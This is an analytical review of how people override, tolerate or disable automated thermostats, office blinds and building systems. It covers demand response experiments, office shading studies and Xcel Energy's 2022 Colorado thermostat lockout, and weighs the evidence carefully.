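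Some people also want to know that they can override, whether or not they do. Three of the five households interviewed in Stockton and all three in Alaska said that being able to override would affect whether they joined a future program. None of the Stockton households named a financial incentive as a factor. The researchers had told everyone that they could adjust the thermostat at any time, and participants said that they did not feel "controlled". Those in Alaska said that this freedom had helped them trust the arrangement and stay in it. If that holds more widely, the option to override can matter even to households that rarely use it, and a utility that removed it for lack of use could lose participants. However, these were small groups of volunteers talking to the people who ran the study, and nobody offered them a version without the option for comparison.

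### Prices and appeals

A utility can try to get people to wait longer before overriding by making it more expensive. During events from 2023 to 2025, Sacramento customers who paid a higher critical-peak price for electricity reduced their demand by an average of 0.98 kW, compared with 0.74 kW for customers whose thermostats the utility adjusted without the extra charge. The gap was smallest in the first hour. In the fourth hour, customers paying the higher price saved about twice as much as the others.

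Fewer overrides would produce this pattern, since people tend to override late in an event. But Liddell and colleagues did not count overrides, and they point out that better-insulated homes or switching off other appliances could explain it too. The utility also didn't assign customers to the two groups at random. Until 2026 it invited only those who were likely to save money under the new prices without changing their habits, although others could ask to join. The invited customers already used less electricity on summer afternoons, so they had less to cut. On the other hand, people who accept such a price may be unusually willing to cut their use. Liddell and colleagues recommend a randomised trial, in which the utility would assign customers to groups after they enrol. Until someone runs one, the extra 0.24 kW is not evidence that price stops people from overriding.

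An appeal to the public interest is a cheaper way to get people to change their thermostat settings. Brewer and Crozier (2025), in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, studied one from January 30, 2019, when a fire struck the largest gas storage facility of Consumers Energy, a Michigan gas and electricity company, while it was around 0°F outside. At about 2:30 pm the company began asking customers, by email and through the media, to turn their heating down. At 10:30 pm the state sent a mobile phone alert asking everyone to set the thermostat to 65°F or lower.

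Brewer and Crozier compared thermostat settings in 3,036 Michigan homes with those in 9,221 homes in four neighbouring states, which had similar weather but no request to turn down the heating. Over the whole emergency, settings in Michigan fell by 1.1°F relative to the other states. In the eight hours before the alert, the request led only an extra 0.4% of households to go down to 65°F or below. After the alert, that figure averaged 14.2% and peaked above 20%. The change began within five minutes of the alert, and compliance was falling by the following evening.

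The households were responding to a voluntary request, not overriding a controller. Their response still shows how much depends on getting people's attention, though the alert did more than get attention. Brewer and Crozier suspect that many households had already heard the request and took it seriously only when the state repeated it, but they can't rule out that the earlier messages didn't reach people.

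The effort of acting also worked against the appeal, because households had to change their thermostats to help, whereas in a demand response event they have to change them to refuse. At least 67% of Ontario participants went along with any given event, even though the program was meant only to relieve summer peaks. In Michigan, about 14% of households turned their heating down to the requested temperature, despite a real emergency and an alert to every phone. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since about 27% of the Michigan homes were normally at 65°F or below already and others turned their heating down without going that far. But the difference is large enough to suggest that many people who accept an event would not have made the same change themselves.

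Some Michigan thermostats stayed low even after the gas company announced that the emergency was over. Brewer and Crozier attribute this to the effort of changing the setting back.

Higher prices may change people's behaviour for longer than appeals do. Brewer and Crozier describe a field experiment in Japan in which appeals reduced household electricity use by 8% for a short time, while higher prices reduced it by 17% for longer. They also cite a study in which appeals to save electricity at peak hours had very little effect compared with prices, and another in which such appeals led people to use more electricity beforehand because they expected a power cut. These experiments measured electricity use, so they don't show whether a higher price would stop someone in a warm room from cancelling an event.

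## Do people go on overriding, settle in, or switch the automation off?

The best evidence on whether people keep overriding automation, stop overriding it, or switch it off comes from an experiment in Ontario, where a thermostat feature raised the setpoint on ordinary weekday afternoons, not just on a few emergency days. Most households overrode their thermostats at some point, but few switched the feature off in the months that followed.

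### The Ontario experiment

More than 90% of Ontario households pay time-of-use prices for electricity, which in the summer of 2019 were highest from 11 am to 5 pm on weekdays. That year ecobee released eco+, a set of software features for existing thermostats. One feature cools the house slightly before the price goes up, then lets it get warmer while electricity is expensive. A slider sets how aggressively the feature does this, from 1, where it does nothing, to 5. The default is 4. *eco FINAL Executive Summary* describes a pilot of about 240,000 thermostats across North America. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) analysed the Ontario part in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*.

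Blonz and colleagues randomised the invitation so that differences between people who chose the feature and people who didn't wouldn't be mistaken for its effect. Economists call this an encouragement design. On August 6, 2019, ecobee sent emails and app notifications to 1,319 of the households in the analysis and nothing to the other 814. About 80% of the invited households signed up for eco+, but only 367 invited households ended up with the feature running. It runs only if the owner also names an electricity provider and confirms that the home pays time-of-use prices, and many people skipped those questions or didn't know the answers.

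Since chance decided who was invited, a later difference between the groups should come from the invitation. The setpoint at peak times rose by about 0.40°F in the invited group relative to the other. The invitation increased the share of households using the feature by about 24 percentage points, averaged over the period. If it changed nothing for anyone else, the effect on the households that used the feature because of it was

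0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7°F.

Blonz and colleagues give 1.68°F, using unrounded figures. The same method shows that the air conditioner ran for 7.3 fewer minutes in each peak hour, an 88% reduction from the uninvited group's average of 8.25 minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 9.6 minutes, so the reduction was large but could have been nearer 60%.

These averages already include everything the households did to resist the feature. If most of them had overridden it every afternoon, the setpoint would hardly have risen.

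### Overriding without switching off

Blonz and colleagues counted an override when someone lowered the setpoint by hand between 11 am and 5 pm. They left out days when a hold, a manually chosen temperature that takes precedence over the schedule and eco+, was already in effect at 10 am. By this measure, people overrode their thermostats on about 5% of summer days, from 2.8% on days that stayed below 70°F to more than 6% on days above 80°F. About 77% of households did so at least once.

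The 5% covers all the households, including those that never had the feature, so it is not the feature's override rate. It was already 5% to 6% before the experiment began. The count also misses some manual control. Before the experiment, a hold was in force for about a third of daytime hours. Most holds expire at the next scheduled change, but an owner who made one indefinite would have disabled the feature without touching the slider, and the log would show one override at most.

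Overrides cancelled the feature's effect on the setpoint while they lasted. The feature raised the setpoint by 1.71°F when nobody was overriding it. During overrides, the setpoint was an estimated 0.40°F below normal, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The air conditioner's running time seems to have recovered too, but there were too few override hours to measure this well. With an ordinary hold, the feature resumed automatically at the next scheduled change.

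Few households turned the automation off after signing up. Blonz and colleagues had slider settings up to late January 2020 for 1,151 households that had signed up for eco+. About 72% apparently never moved the slider, since their last recorded setting was the one they had first chosen. Of the 318 who changed it, 55% moved it down and 45% moved it up. Seventy-six households, or 7%, turned eco+ off by moving the slider down to 1. Another 100 had chosen 1 when they signed up, so about 15% had it off at some point.

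These figures probably make the feature look more acceptable than it was. Only about a third of the households that signed up ever had it running, and the rest had no automatic afternoon warming to object to. If all 76 deactivations came from the 367 invited households that did have it running, 21% of those households switched it off. The air conditioning season also ended in October, so the slider record covers only about two months of warm afternoons. Blonz and colleagues expect the savings to continue in later summers, which is plausible, but nobody in the experiment had yet been through a second summer with the feature on.

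### Thermostats that saved no energy

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two earlier experiments in California with a much less encouraging result. The 1,385 households had volunteered at places such as malls and festivals. About half were offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat, which 73% of them had installed, and the rest kept their old thermostats. Over 18 months in 2012 and 2013, the smart thermostats' estimated effects were −0.09% on electricity use and +1.70% on gas use, neither distinguishable from zero.

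Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. The gas result is hard to reconcile with its prediction. The electricity result is too imprecise to rule out the predicted saving, because its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% less electricity to 4% more.

Brandon and colleagues attribute the disappointing results to the users. They examined almost four million log entries from 372 of the new thermostats, mostly from the second half of 2012. People had no trouble programming them, and more than half set a schedule on the day of installation. The scheduled temperatures averaged 78.8°F for cooling and 64°F for heating, slightly more energy-saving than the US Department of Energy recommends. But people overrode their own schedules 1.7 times a day, usually to get more cooling in summer or more heating in winter.

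This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Households that scheduled more temperature changes than the median used 8% less gas than the control group, and the top tenth used 19% less. Brandon and colleagues warn that the thermostat may not have caused these differences, because people who program it diligently may differ in other ways. Their own results support this warning. Households that were assigned a new thermostat but were missing from the log used about 12% more gas than the control group. This group includes homes where the thermostat was never installed, so it can't have affected their gas use.

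The evidence against overrides is even weaker. Households that rarely overrode did not use significantly less gas than the control group. The tenth that overrode most used about 32% more, but their houses may have been colder. People also turn up ordinary thermostats when they are cold. The control group's old thermostats did not log these changes, so nobody knows whether 1.7 manual changes a day was more than these households would have made with ordinary thermostats.

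The two sets of results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Brandon and colleagues compared smart thermostats with old ones, whereas everyone in the Ontario experiment had already owned a smart thermostat for at least a year. A household could therefore save nothing by buying the thermostat and then save electricity by turning on the feature.

The automation also differed. In California, the savings depended on people writing their own schedule and then leaving it alone. In Ontario, the software raised the setpoint every weekday afternoon, and overriding it once did not stop it for good. Most of the California households also paid for electricity based on how much they used, not when they used it, so they had less reason to tolerate a warm afternoon.

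The override counts aren't comparable either. The California figure includes changes up or down at any hour, such as turning the heating down before going out, while the Ontario figure includes only requests for more cooling at peak times.

Even the California thermostats seemed to save electricity on 18 days when the utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, asked customers to cut back. Homes with the new thermostats used about 4% less than the control group on those days. Similar alerts from the state's grid operator had no detectable effect, and Brandon and colleagues can't explain the difference.

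### What past behaviour predicts

Neither experiment followed individual households through enough events to show whether overriding becomes a habit. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* comes closer, finding that earlier overrides are critical for predicting later ones. But earlier overrides would also predict later ones if some households always overrode more than others and nobody's behaviour changed.

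Suppose 20% of households have a 60% chance of overriding any event, and the other 80% have a 5% chance. The override rate is then

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 16%.

Three quarters of those who override the first event come from the override-prone group. At the second event, 46% of the people who overrode the first one do so again, compared with 10% of those who didn't. This gap exists only because a larger share of the people who overrode the first event are override-prone. The first event had no effect on anyone in this example, although an analyst might conclude from the gap that overriding once makes people more likely to do it again.

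Fixed differences of this kind seem to explain at least part of the real pattern, since *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* could identify likely overriders before they had experienced any events. The study of 5,000 households found that earlier exposure to events also mattered, so experience may change people too. But people who dislike events may leave before experiencing many.

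The longest record suggests that many people hardly change their settings. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues examined data from 1,263 California ecobee thermostats between 2017 and 2025. They classified 63.4% of the households as "Passive Default". These households used only the factory schedules (Home, Sleep and Away), and the group's setpoints didn't drift over the nine years. Even the pandemic in 2020, which kept many people at home all day, had no visible effect on them.

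Another 29.5% added their own schedules, some with names such as "flex alert", "peak cost" and "save power", apparently to do a little demand response themselves. A further 3.2% kept the factory schedule names but chose much lower heating temperatures, so a factory name doesn't prove that the settings were left alone.

This record describes schedules and does not include overrides. A person can leave a schedule alone for nine years and still adjust the temperature by hand most days, as many people in Kane and Sharma's data did. A steady group average could also hide individual changes that cancel out. Still, the contrast suggests that people who readily correct the room temperature may never change the schedule that keeps producing it.

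### Four explanations for a low override rate

People who rarely override a controller, or do so less over time, may be satisfied with it, may have become used to it, or may never have got round to changing it. The people who objected may also have left. The same explanations could apply when users of AI agents change how often they intervene as they gain experience.

Satisfaction probably explains much of the Ontario result. After the setpoint rose at 11 am, houses took about three hours to become noticeably warmer. The two thirds of households that were least often at home had no significant increase in discomfort. The remaining third spent the day about half a degree further from their preferred temperature and saved 22 to 29 Canadian cents. Almost half of the households that changed the slider moved it up, so they evidently wanted more of what the feature offered.

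Some of the apparent satisfaction with automation comes from people being out when it acts. Davis-Young (2025) interviewed a customer of Salt River Project, an Arizona utility that raises her thermostat by about 4°F for a couple of hours, six or seven times a summer. The customer said the house had never felt too hot during an event, but also that "sometimes we're just not home".

Habituation could mean that people come to like a warmer house, or that they stop noticing the change. A 2024 program run by Hydro One, another Ontario utility, offers little sign that people come to like it. According to Users TCP's *Encouraging customers to take up DR-enrolled smart thermostats* (2026), enrolled homes used about 0.53 kWh less per hour than other homes during events. In the month after the last event, they used only 0.02 kWh less at the same times of day, which is indistinguishable from zero. So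 people don't seem to have kept their houses warmer once the utility stopped adjusting their thermostats. This is a weak test, however, because there is less cooling to cut in September.

People can also get used to the reasons for putting up with discomfort, which would make them override more. Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani (2025) studied smart thermostats during a California heatwave and found that people quickly got used to the state's voluntary requests to save electricity. An emergency alert to their phones reversed this. It also reduced the rate at which they overrode automated adjustments and made the demand response technology three times as effective. The override rate apparently fell because the alert gave people a striking reason to cooperate.

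Inertia is hard to distinguish from satisfaction in the Ontario data. The average slider setting stayed just below 4, the default everyone started with. People may have left it there because it suited them or because they never opened the menu. Blonz and colleagues argue that their results don't just reflect inertia, since people did override their thermostats when they were uncomfortable. But people who will change the temperature may still not look for the slider, which takes more effort and brings no immediate relief. Méndez and colleagues suggest that a confusing interface, a lack of feedback or simple satisfaction could explain their passive majority, but say they can't tell which from their data.

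When people leave, the override rate can fall even if nobody changes their behaviour, just as it does when frequent overriders are removed. Long-term research can have a similar problem. Méndez and colleagues kept the thermostats with the longest and most complete records, so their sample is less likely to include people who gave up on their thermostats.

Ordinary override logs can't separate these explanations, but a utility could do so with a few additions to its program.

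| Explanation | What the utility could do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Survey people at home during events | Those who don't override say they are comfortable |
| Habituation | Enrol households in different years, at random | Experienced households override less than new ones on the same afternoon |
| Inertia | Give households different default settings, at random | They stay near whatever setting they were given |
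| Departure | Keep records of everyone who ever enrolled | The rate falls for the program but not for the individual households that stay |

In the habituation test, the utility would have to keep track of people who left and count them as refusing the events. Otherwise the experienced group would look more tolerant than the new group by the second summer, even if nobody had got used to the events, because some of its unhappiest members would have gone. The explanations can also overlap, since someone might stay at the default for a year out of inertia and also be happy with it.

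### Adjustments that nobody notices

Some companies now try to make their thermostat adjustments too small to notice. St. John's *As utility costs rise, can 'background' smart thermostats offer relief?* describes Energy Shift, a program run by the company Renew Home. About 5 million US customers have agreed to let it adjust their thermostats throughout the day to avoid expensive hours or use cleaner electricity. A Renew Home executive said the goal was for the changes "to really be imperceptible", and that customers could cancel whenever they liked.

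Small changes can still save a lot of electricity. In 2025 Renew Home and Salt River Project ran six test events in about 28,500 Phoenix-area homes. The utility reported an average reduction of 1.1 kW per home, compared with 1.3 kW in its standard thermostat program. (The reported total of 27 megawatts implies slightly less, about 0.95 kW per home.)

If the changes really are imperceptible, hardly anyone will override them, and we can learn almost nothing from the override rate about whether people approve. In the formula for override capacity, n, the chance of noticing, is close to zero by design. Customers have accepted the arrangement as a whole, but they aren't accepting or refusing each adjustment, because they don't know when it happens.

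This seems fine for ordinary comfort. A change that nobody feels does little harm, and a notification for every adjustment would be a nuisance. Most people presumably sign up for such a service because they don't want to think about their thermostat.

Forgetting about the automation is less satisfactory when something goes wrong or the purpose changes. If a fault leaves the setpoint too high, a resident who has forgotten about the program may call someone to repair the air conditioner while the thermostat keeps following the faulty setpoint. A customer who signed up to save money might feel differently about helping a utility manage peak demand. Salt River Project is considering paying Energy Shift customers to allow larger or more frequent changes, which would at least give them a new decision to make.

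A company could test whether its customers accept thermostat changes only because they don't notice them. It could send a randomly chosen group a monthly summary of when their thermostats changed, by how much and why, and compare cancellations in that group with those among customers who got no summary. If the summary had little effect on cancellations, that would be much better evidence of approval than a low override rate.

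## What do office workers and building operators do with automatic systems?

Office workers seem much more willing than householders to switch automation off. In the Ontario experiment, 7% of the households that signed up for automatic thermostat changes later turned them off with the slider. Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues (2014), in *Building automation and perceived control*, followed 40 Dutch offices with automatic exterior venetian blinds. Workers could override the blinds or switch off the automatic mode, and in most of the offices they had switched it off permanently.

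Over five months the blinds moved 3,433 times, or 0.86 times per office per working day. Users started 73.6% of these movements (about 2,530) and the controller started the rest (about 900). The 73.6% is not an override rate, because users start every movement where the automatic mode is off, and those movements don't reverse anything the controller did.

The split between user and automatic movements is consistent with different override rates. Suppose 25 of the offices had the automatic mode off and their occupants made 2,000 of the adjustments. The other 15 offices would then have had 900 automatic movements and about 530 by users. The override rate would be 59% if all 530 reversed an automatic movement, and 29% if only half did.

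The automation seems to have annoyed occupants partly because they did not understand why the blinds were going up or down, and felt that they often moved at the wrong moment. *Optimizing Automated Shading Systems in Office Buildings by Exploring Occupant Behaviour* (Derbas, 2024) attributes these reasons to later work by Meerbeek's team. That work, *Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving* (Meerbeek, de Bakker and colleagues, 2016), also tested giving people more information. As Derbas describes it, the test put 48 participants in a mock office with a virtual window, and suggested that people accept automatic blinds more readily when an interface shows what the system is doing and will do next. A virtual window produces no real glare or heat, so the test is weak evidence of whether people would leave the automatic mode on for months.

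Dutch workers who switched to manual rated their comfort slightly lower than those who kept the automatic mode. Switching may have made them less comfortable, or people in the rooms with the most glare may have been the most likely to switch. We can't tell which from the ratings because nobody assigned the modes at random.

*Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption* (Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues, 2014) used the recorded blind movements to simulate the energy needed for heating and cooling. The daily average was 871 "W/day" (presumably watt-hours) for people using the automatic mode and 2,573 for manual users, almost three times as much. If the simulation is roughly right, the offices that disabled the automatic mode lost most of its benefit.

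Many more people may disable blinds than thermostat features because a blind moves suddenly, often noisily, and can block the view, whereas a house warms over hours. The Ontario households also saved money by putting up with the automation, while office workers rarely pay the energy bill.

### How often workers reverse a movement

Studies of offices where the automation stayed on give a better idea of the override rate. Reinhart and Voss monitored ten German offices with automatic external blinds on 174 weekdays. According to Derbas, occupants corrected 48% of the automatic adjustments, a higher rate than in any of the thermostat programs. Of those corrections, 88% reopened blinds that the controller had just closed.

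*Semi-automated vs manually controlled dynamic facades* (Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work with overrides "as high as 88 %", which may be the same figure with a different meaning. If it refers to these German offices, it is unclear whether 88% of corrections were reopenings, as Derbas reports, or people reversed 88% of closures, which would be a much worse result for the controller.

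On either reading, the blinds closed too readily for the occupants. The controller lowered them when light on the façade exceeded 28,000 lux, which is very roughly 250 to 300 watts of sunlight per square metre. Occupants tolerated the lowered blinds only when sunlight exceeded 450 watts per square metre on the façade, or when direct sunlight on the desk exceeded 50 watts per square metre.

In the New York Times building in Manhattan, people had the opposite complaint, and 70% of their actions lowered the automatic shades. Derbas summarises a year of records from the motors. Four fifths of the motors had an average of 18 overrides each, lasting 38 hours in total over the year. The remaining fifth had 199 each, lasting 757 hours. The busiest fifth therefore accounted for

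(0.2 × 199) / (0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 199) ≈ 73%

of all overrides. This resembles the pattern in homes, where a minority of households does much of the overriding, but a motor is not a person. A shade in a badly lit corner might attract overrides whoever sat beside it. To separate the two explanations, a building manager could check whether the overrides follow people when they change desks.

### Easier controls get more use

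Sadeghi and colleagues varied the degree of automation and the ease of the controls in four identical private offices in Indiana with motorised shades and dimmable lights, over 40 days in the spring of 2015. One setup was fully automatic, and another let people override the automation with a remote control. The other two were fully manual, one with a wall switch and the other with a web page. Derbas reports that the 147 participants used the controls significantly more when they had the web page, and rated their comfort lowest under full automation. Four offices over 40 days make 160 office-days, so most people probably spent about a day there, which is enough time to form an impression of the shades but not to get used to them or give up on them.

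People in other offices also use controls more when they are convenient. Workers in eight French offices with remote-controlled blinds adjusted them three times as often as workers in seven offices with hand-operated ones, according to Derbas. In *Design considerations for interactive office lighting interface characteristics, shared and hybrid control*, 43 people who could control the lights in a real office, some of them from a smartphone, did so 3,937 times in ten weeks, or nearly twice per person per working day. If overrides increase after a building gets a new app, it may be because people can now easily make changes they already wanted, rather than because the automation got worse.

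A good controller can also save people work. Luna-Navarro, Lori and colleagues studied 11 of the 14 people in an open-plan office in north-east Italy in late 2020. The blinds were automatic with an override for 17 days, manual for the next 17, and automatic again for the last 17. The controller tilted the slats to block strong sun in people's field of view, and otherwise kept them horizontal to let in daylight. An override paused the automation for 30 minutes.

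People adjusted the blinds only two or three times a day on average, and most often in the manual period, mainly because of glare. But they adjusted them less in the second automatic period than in the first, with the same controller. The sun was weaker by then and often didn't trigger the controller. The season can evidently affect the number of overrides as much as the control mode does, so any comparison between three consecutive periods is unreliable.

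An experiment in a test office in Cambridge, England, had the opposite result. In *The influence of occupant behaviour on the energy performance of single office*, Luna-Navarro, Gaetani and colleagues (2022) had eight volunteers each spend one day with manual blinds and one with automatic blinds that they could override, in random order. The volunteers adjusted the blinds 25 times under automation and 13 times under manual control. The Cambridge controller was designed to save energy, while the Italian one was designed to prevent glare and keep the view. People plausibly correct a controller more often when it is designed for a goal other than their own. But the 13 manual adjustments apparently came from just two of the eight volunteers, so one more person who adjusted the blinds often could have changed the comparison.

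The Cambridge overrides also made the energy forecast wrong. A simulation without overrides predicted that the automatic blinds would reduce the electricity used for heating and cooling, but measured use was higher on the automatic days than on the manual ones. The weather may explain some of this, since each person used the two modes on different days. The result is still a reason for caution about the threefold difference in the Dutch offices, which also came from a simulation, although that one drew on real blind use.

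In a 2026 laboratory study, *Interface design for lighting and shading controls*, de la Barra, Martinez-Alcaraz and colleagues asked 20 people to try six ways of operating a shade and a lamp in a small office in Delft. The controls were switches or tablets, on the wall or on the desk, and gave varying amounts of information about what the system was doing. Partway through each trial, the shade and lights changed automatically, and the participants had to put them back.

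Participants expected to prefer simple switches, but after an hour of practice they preferred the tablets with more information. Their satisfaction with an interface depended most on whether they could reach it. The coefficient for reachability in the statistical model was 2.317. If that is per point on the five-point rating scale, each extra point for reachability multiplied the odds of a higher overall satisfaction rating by about ten (e^2.317 ≈ 10.1). Because the researchers told everyone to reverse the automatic change, the study can't show how many would have done so unprompted.

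### Does an override help people who seldom use it?

Many researchers believe that people accept automation more readily when they can override it, even if they rarely do. This is plausible because *A review of select human-building interfaces and their relationship to human behavior* (Day, McIlvennie and colleagues, 2020) describes evidence that people tolerate a wider range of temperatures when they have effective means of control. Similarly, a worker who can raise the blind at any time may not mind waiting ten minutes to see whether the sun goes in.

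But Derbas cites Fanger and Toftum, who argued that people with less control over their surroundings also expect less comfort. If so, a building that never had an override might get fewer complaints than one whose override disappoints people.

The experiments mostly support the first view, though they are small. Vine, Lee and colleagues (1998), in *Office Worker Response to an Automated Venetian Blind and Electric Lighting System*, tested 14 federal employees in Oakland, California. Each spent an hour in each of three modes, in random order. In the intermediate mode, the blinds and lights were automatic, but people could adjust settings such as the brightness and how often the blinds moved. De la Barra Luegmayer (2026), in *Towards Occupant-Centered Automated Façades*, reports the results as percentages, but numbers of people are easier to judge.

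| | Fully automatic | Automatic, adjustable | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the lighting | 57% (8 people) | 71% (10 people) | 64% (9 people) |
| Satisfied with the control system | 7% (1 person) | 29% (4 people) | 57% (8 people) |

The increase from 7% to 29% is three people. If only three people changed their answer between the two modes, and each was equally likely to change it in either direction, all three would change in the same direction by chance one time in four. The difference between full automation and manual control is more convincing. Even so, Vine and colleagues concluded that most participants were satisfied with the system and had few complaints, so people could dislike the controls without disliking the room.

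An override doesn't always improve ratings. In a study of windows that tint electrically, which de la Barra Luegmayer also tabulates, people rated the automatic controls 4.1 out of 5 without an override and 3.8 with one. Those windows darken slowly and silently, so people may have had little reason to intervene.

De la Barra Luegmayer reviewed 91 studies of automated façades, 30 of which involved people, and found no strong consensus on whether automation makes occupants more or less satisfied. Of 60 results, 21 were negative, 21 were positive and 18 showed no effect. The review's text and table disagree about automation with an override. According to the text, it consistently led to higher thermal satisfaction and fewer discomfort events than manual control. In the table, thermal satisfaction in one of the two relevant studies was 3 out of 5 with the override and 4 with manual control. In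 the other study, people reported 12 thermal discomfort events with the override and 7 without automation.

Many of these comparisons can't show whether the option to override matters, because they change too much at once. *Our Inherent Desire for Control* reports higher satisfaction in a prototype office where people could operate the window and shading than in a fully automatic one. But the first office also had no automation, so the option to control the room may not explain the difference. The Italian study compared automation that people could override with manual control, and had no fully automatic period.

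None of these studies isolates the value of having an override that people hardly use. A researcher could do this by giving two groups the same automatic blinds, with a working override for only one group, on days when the blinds do nearly what everyone wants. If hardly anyone used the override and that group was still happier, the difference would come from having the option. The comparison would need to include everyone in both groups, because people who never use the override were probably comfortable anyway, and comparing only them with the other group would exaggerate the option's benefit.

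A dummy thermostat, connected to nothing, would be an even harsher test of whether people only need to believe that they have control. If so, it should please them as much as a real one, at least until somebody notices that it doesn't change the temperature. Day and colleagues' account suggests that their satisfaction wouldn't last, since it depends on the control working. A dummy would also be a pseudo-option, like a broken stop button.

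People can mistake a working thermostat for a dummy. Day and colleagues explain that people get frustrated when they change the setting and feel no improvement, partly because a room takes so long to respond. Some then leave a window open in winter instead of turning the heating down. A display that confirms the request and shows when the room should be comfortable might prevent some of this.

In most of the Dutch offices, occupants stopped using the automatic mode even though they could override it, so an override isn't enough to make people accept automation. Switching the automation off is less work than reversing the same unwanted movement every sunny morning.

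### Equipment left in manual mode

Large buildings usually have a building automation system, a computer that runs the heating, cooling and ventilation, and often the lights. An operator can put a fan, valve or setpoint into manual mode, which holds it at a chosen value until someone releases it. Operators call this an override, but it is closer to disabling the automatic control of that item.

Operators often have good reasons to switch equipment to manual mode. A sensor may have failed, a fan may keep starting and stopping, or a tenant may need air conditioning for a Saturday meeting. Manual mode is also a quick way to end a complaint. Afterwards the operator has little reason to switch back to automatic, because people complain when a room is too hot but hardly anyone notices a fan running at 3 am.

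A forgotten override can cost far more than the original problem. Suppose a 10 kW ventilation fan normally runs for 55 hours a week. An operator switches it to manual for an eight-hour Saturday event, which uses 80 kWh, and forgets to switch it back. The fan now runs for all 168 hours of the week and wastes

(168 − 55) × 10 = 1,130 kWh

every week. At $0.15 per kWh that is about $170 a week, or $8,800 a year, and more if the building also heats or cools the extra air.

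The waste depends mostly on how long it takes someone to notice. If operators forget overrides at random times, each one lasts on average for half the interval between checks. This fan would waste about 565 kWh before someone found the override with a weekly check, and about 29,000 kWh with a yearly audit. An operator who read a list of everything in manual mode each Monday would avoid about 98% of the waste expected with a yearly audit, and the system would be no harder to override.

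Another remedy is to make overrides expire automatically. The Italian blinds returned to automatic control after 30 minutes, so a forgotten override could not last, but a worker who still disagreed with the controller had to override it again. Expiry would suit the Saturday meeting but not the failed sensor, because the controller would start acting on false readings again, perhaps at night when nobody was there. When something needs repair, a safer system would remind the operator and leave the equipment in manual mode until someone confirms that it works.

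### Two differences from the home

An office worker may share a blind with a dozen colleagues. Day and colleagues note that people face spoken or unspoken limits on how far they can adjust shared controls for their own benefit. Derbas cites one study in which people adjusted shades more readily in single offices than in shared ones, and another in which workers held back for fear of annoying their office mates.

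It is easy to misread the resulting log. Suppose a worker alone in an office would reverse an unwanted closure 20% of the time. If six such people shared a blind and acted independently, at least one of them would reverse it

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%

of the time. If politeness made each of them only a quarter as likely to act, the figure would be 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%. The shared blind would still have more overrides than the private one, although everyone in the room was holding back. And each override would impose one person's preference on the other five, some of whom may have welcomed the shade.

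De la Barra, Martinez-Alcaraz and colleagues found that people preferred desk controls for themselves but wall controls for shared offices, so that everyone could see and reach them. They also cite earlier research suggesting that people avoid using wall controls to prevent conflict. So a wall control may be fairer but get less use from the people who most need it.

The other difference is that the person who feels the effect often can't override the controller. This was unusual at home, as with the parent asleep in the hot bedroom, but it is normal in a large office, where an operator elsewhere controls the equipment. A worker who is too hot has to complain, the complaint has to reach the operator, and the operator has to decide whether it is justified without feeling the temperature in the room.

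With invented numbers, suppose an office is dangerously hot. The worker notices with probability 0.95 and reports it with probability 0.5. The operator judges the report correctly with probability 0.8, acts in time with probability 0.6, and succeeds with probability 0.95. The override capacity is then

0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.95 ≈ 0.22.

An operator who always acted in time would raise this only to 0.36, because half the problems would still go unreported. A thermostat within the worker's reach would remove the reporting step. The operator's advantage is a view of the whole building. A worker who turns up the cooling may not know that the same fan serves a room next door where people are already cold.

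## When can the operator block an override, and what does the law say?

An operator can block an override if its equipment allows this and neither the law nor the contract forbids it. Xcel Energy, a utility that serves Colorado, did so in August 2022, when it locked about 22,000 smart thermostats for several hours.

### The Colorado lockouts

Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that Tony Talarico tried to cool a house in Arvada, but the thermostat stayed at 78 or 79°F and displayed a message about an energy emergency. Talarico had normally been able to override such events. A power plant unit had gone offline on a day when temperatures reached the 90s and people were using their air conditioners heavily. Some customers reported on social media that indoor temperatures were as high as 88°F.

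The thermostats were enrolled in Xcel's AC Rewards program, which paid customers $100 for joining and $25 a year after that. The program had 22,190 participants in Colorado, about 1.5% of Xcel's customers there, according to 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time*. Xcel had never before used the lock in the program's six years.

An Xcel executive pointed out that customers had chosen to take part. They had also formally accepted the lock. Xcel stated on its website that customers could opt out of events at any time, except in rare system emergencies. Under the program's Minnesota terms, which Xcel gave to South Dakota's utility regulator in 2019, customers can leave a "Voluntary Event" at any time but cannot leave a "Mandatory Event". Xcel may call a mandatory event only during a level 2 grid alert, which means that an electricity supplier can no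 longer meet its customers' expected needs. The Colorado terms may have differed.

The Minnesota terms also discourage frequent overriding of voluntary events. Xcel reviews opt-out rates every year and can remove customers who opt out often, or change their terms. When the South Dakota regulator asked why Xcel should pay a rebate to people who could opt out, Xcel Energy's *Data Request No. 1-22* (2019) cited this review. A customer who leaves the program within a year can't rejoin for 12 months, and one who leaves within two years of getting a free thermostat may have to pay for it.

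Some customers, including Talarico, did not know that Xcel could lock their thermostats. Denver7 later reported that Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley had paid $99 for a repair visit because she thought her air conditioner was broken, and the technician found nothing wrong. She had joined Saver's Switch, an older Xcel program, a decade earlier. Another customer, Thomas Nunley, said that Xcel had locked his thermostat even though he had never enrolled. A partner or previous owner might have enrolled it, but Denver7 gives no explanation.

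Xcel already knew before the lockout that its communication was poor. Xcel Energy's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes an evaluation of the 2020 season by the consultancy Guidehouse. Most new participants expected advance notice by app or email, but the program sent it only through the thermostat's app, and few people remembered getting it. Guidehouse advised Xcel to explain more openly why, when and how often it called events, and to promote customers' control of their devices in its marketing. The marketing advice was risky because the program could block overrides. Xcel promised better communication about that year's events in April 2022, four months before the lockout.

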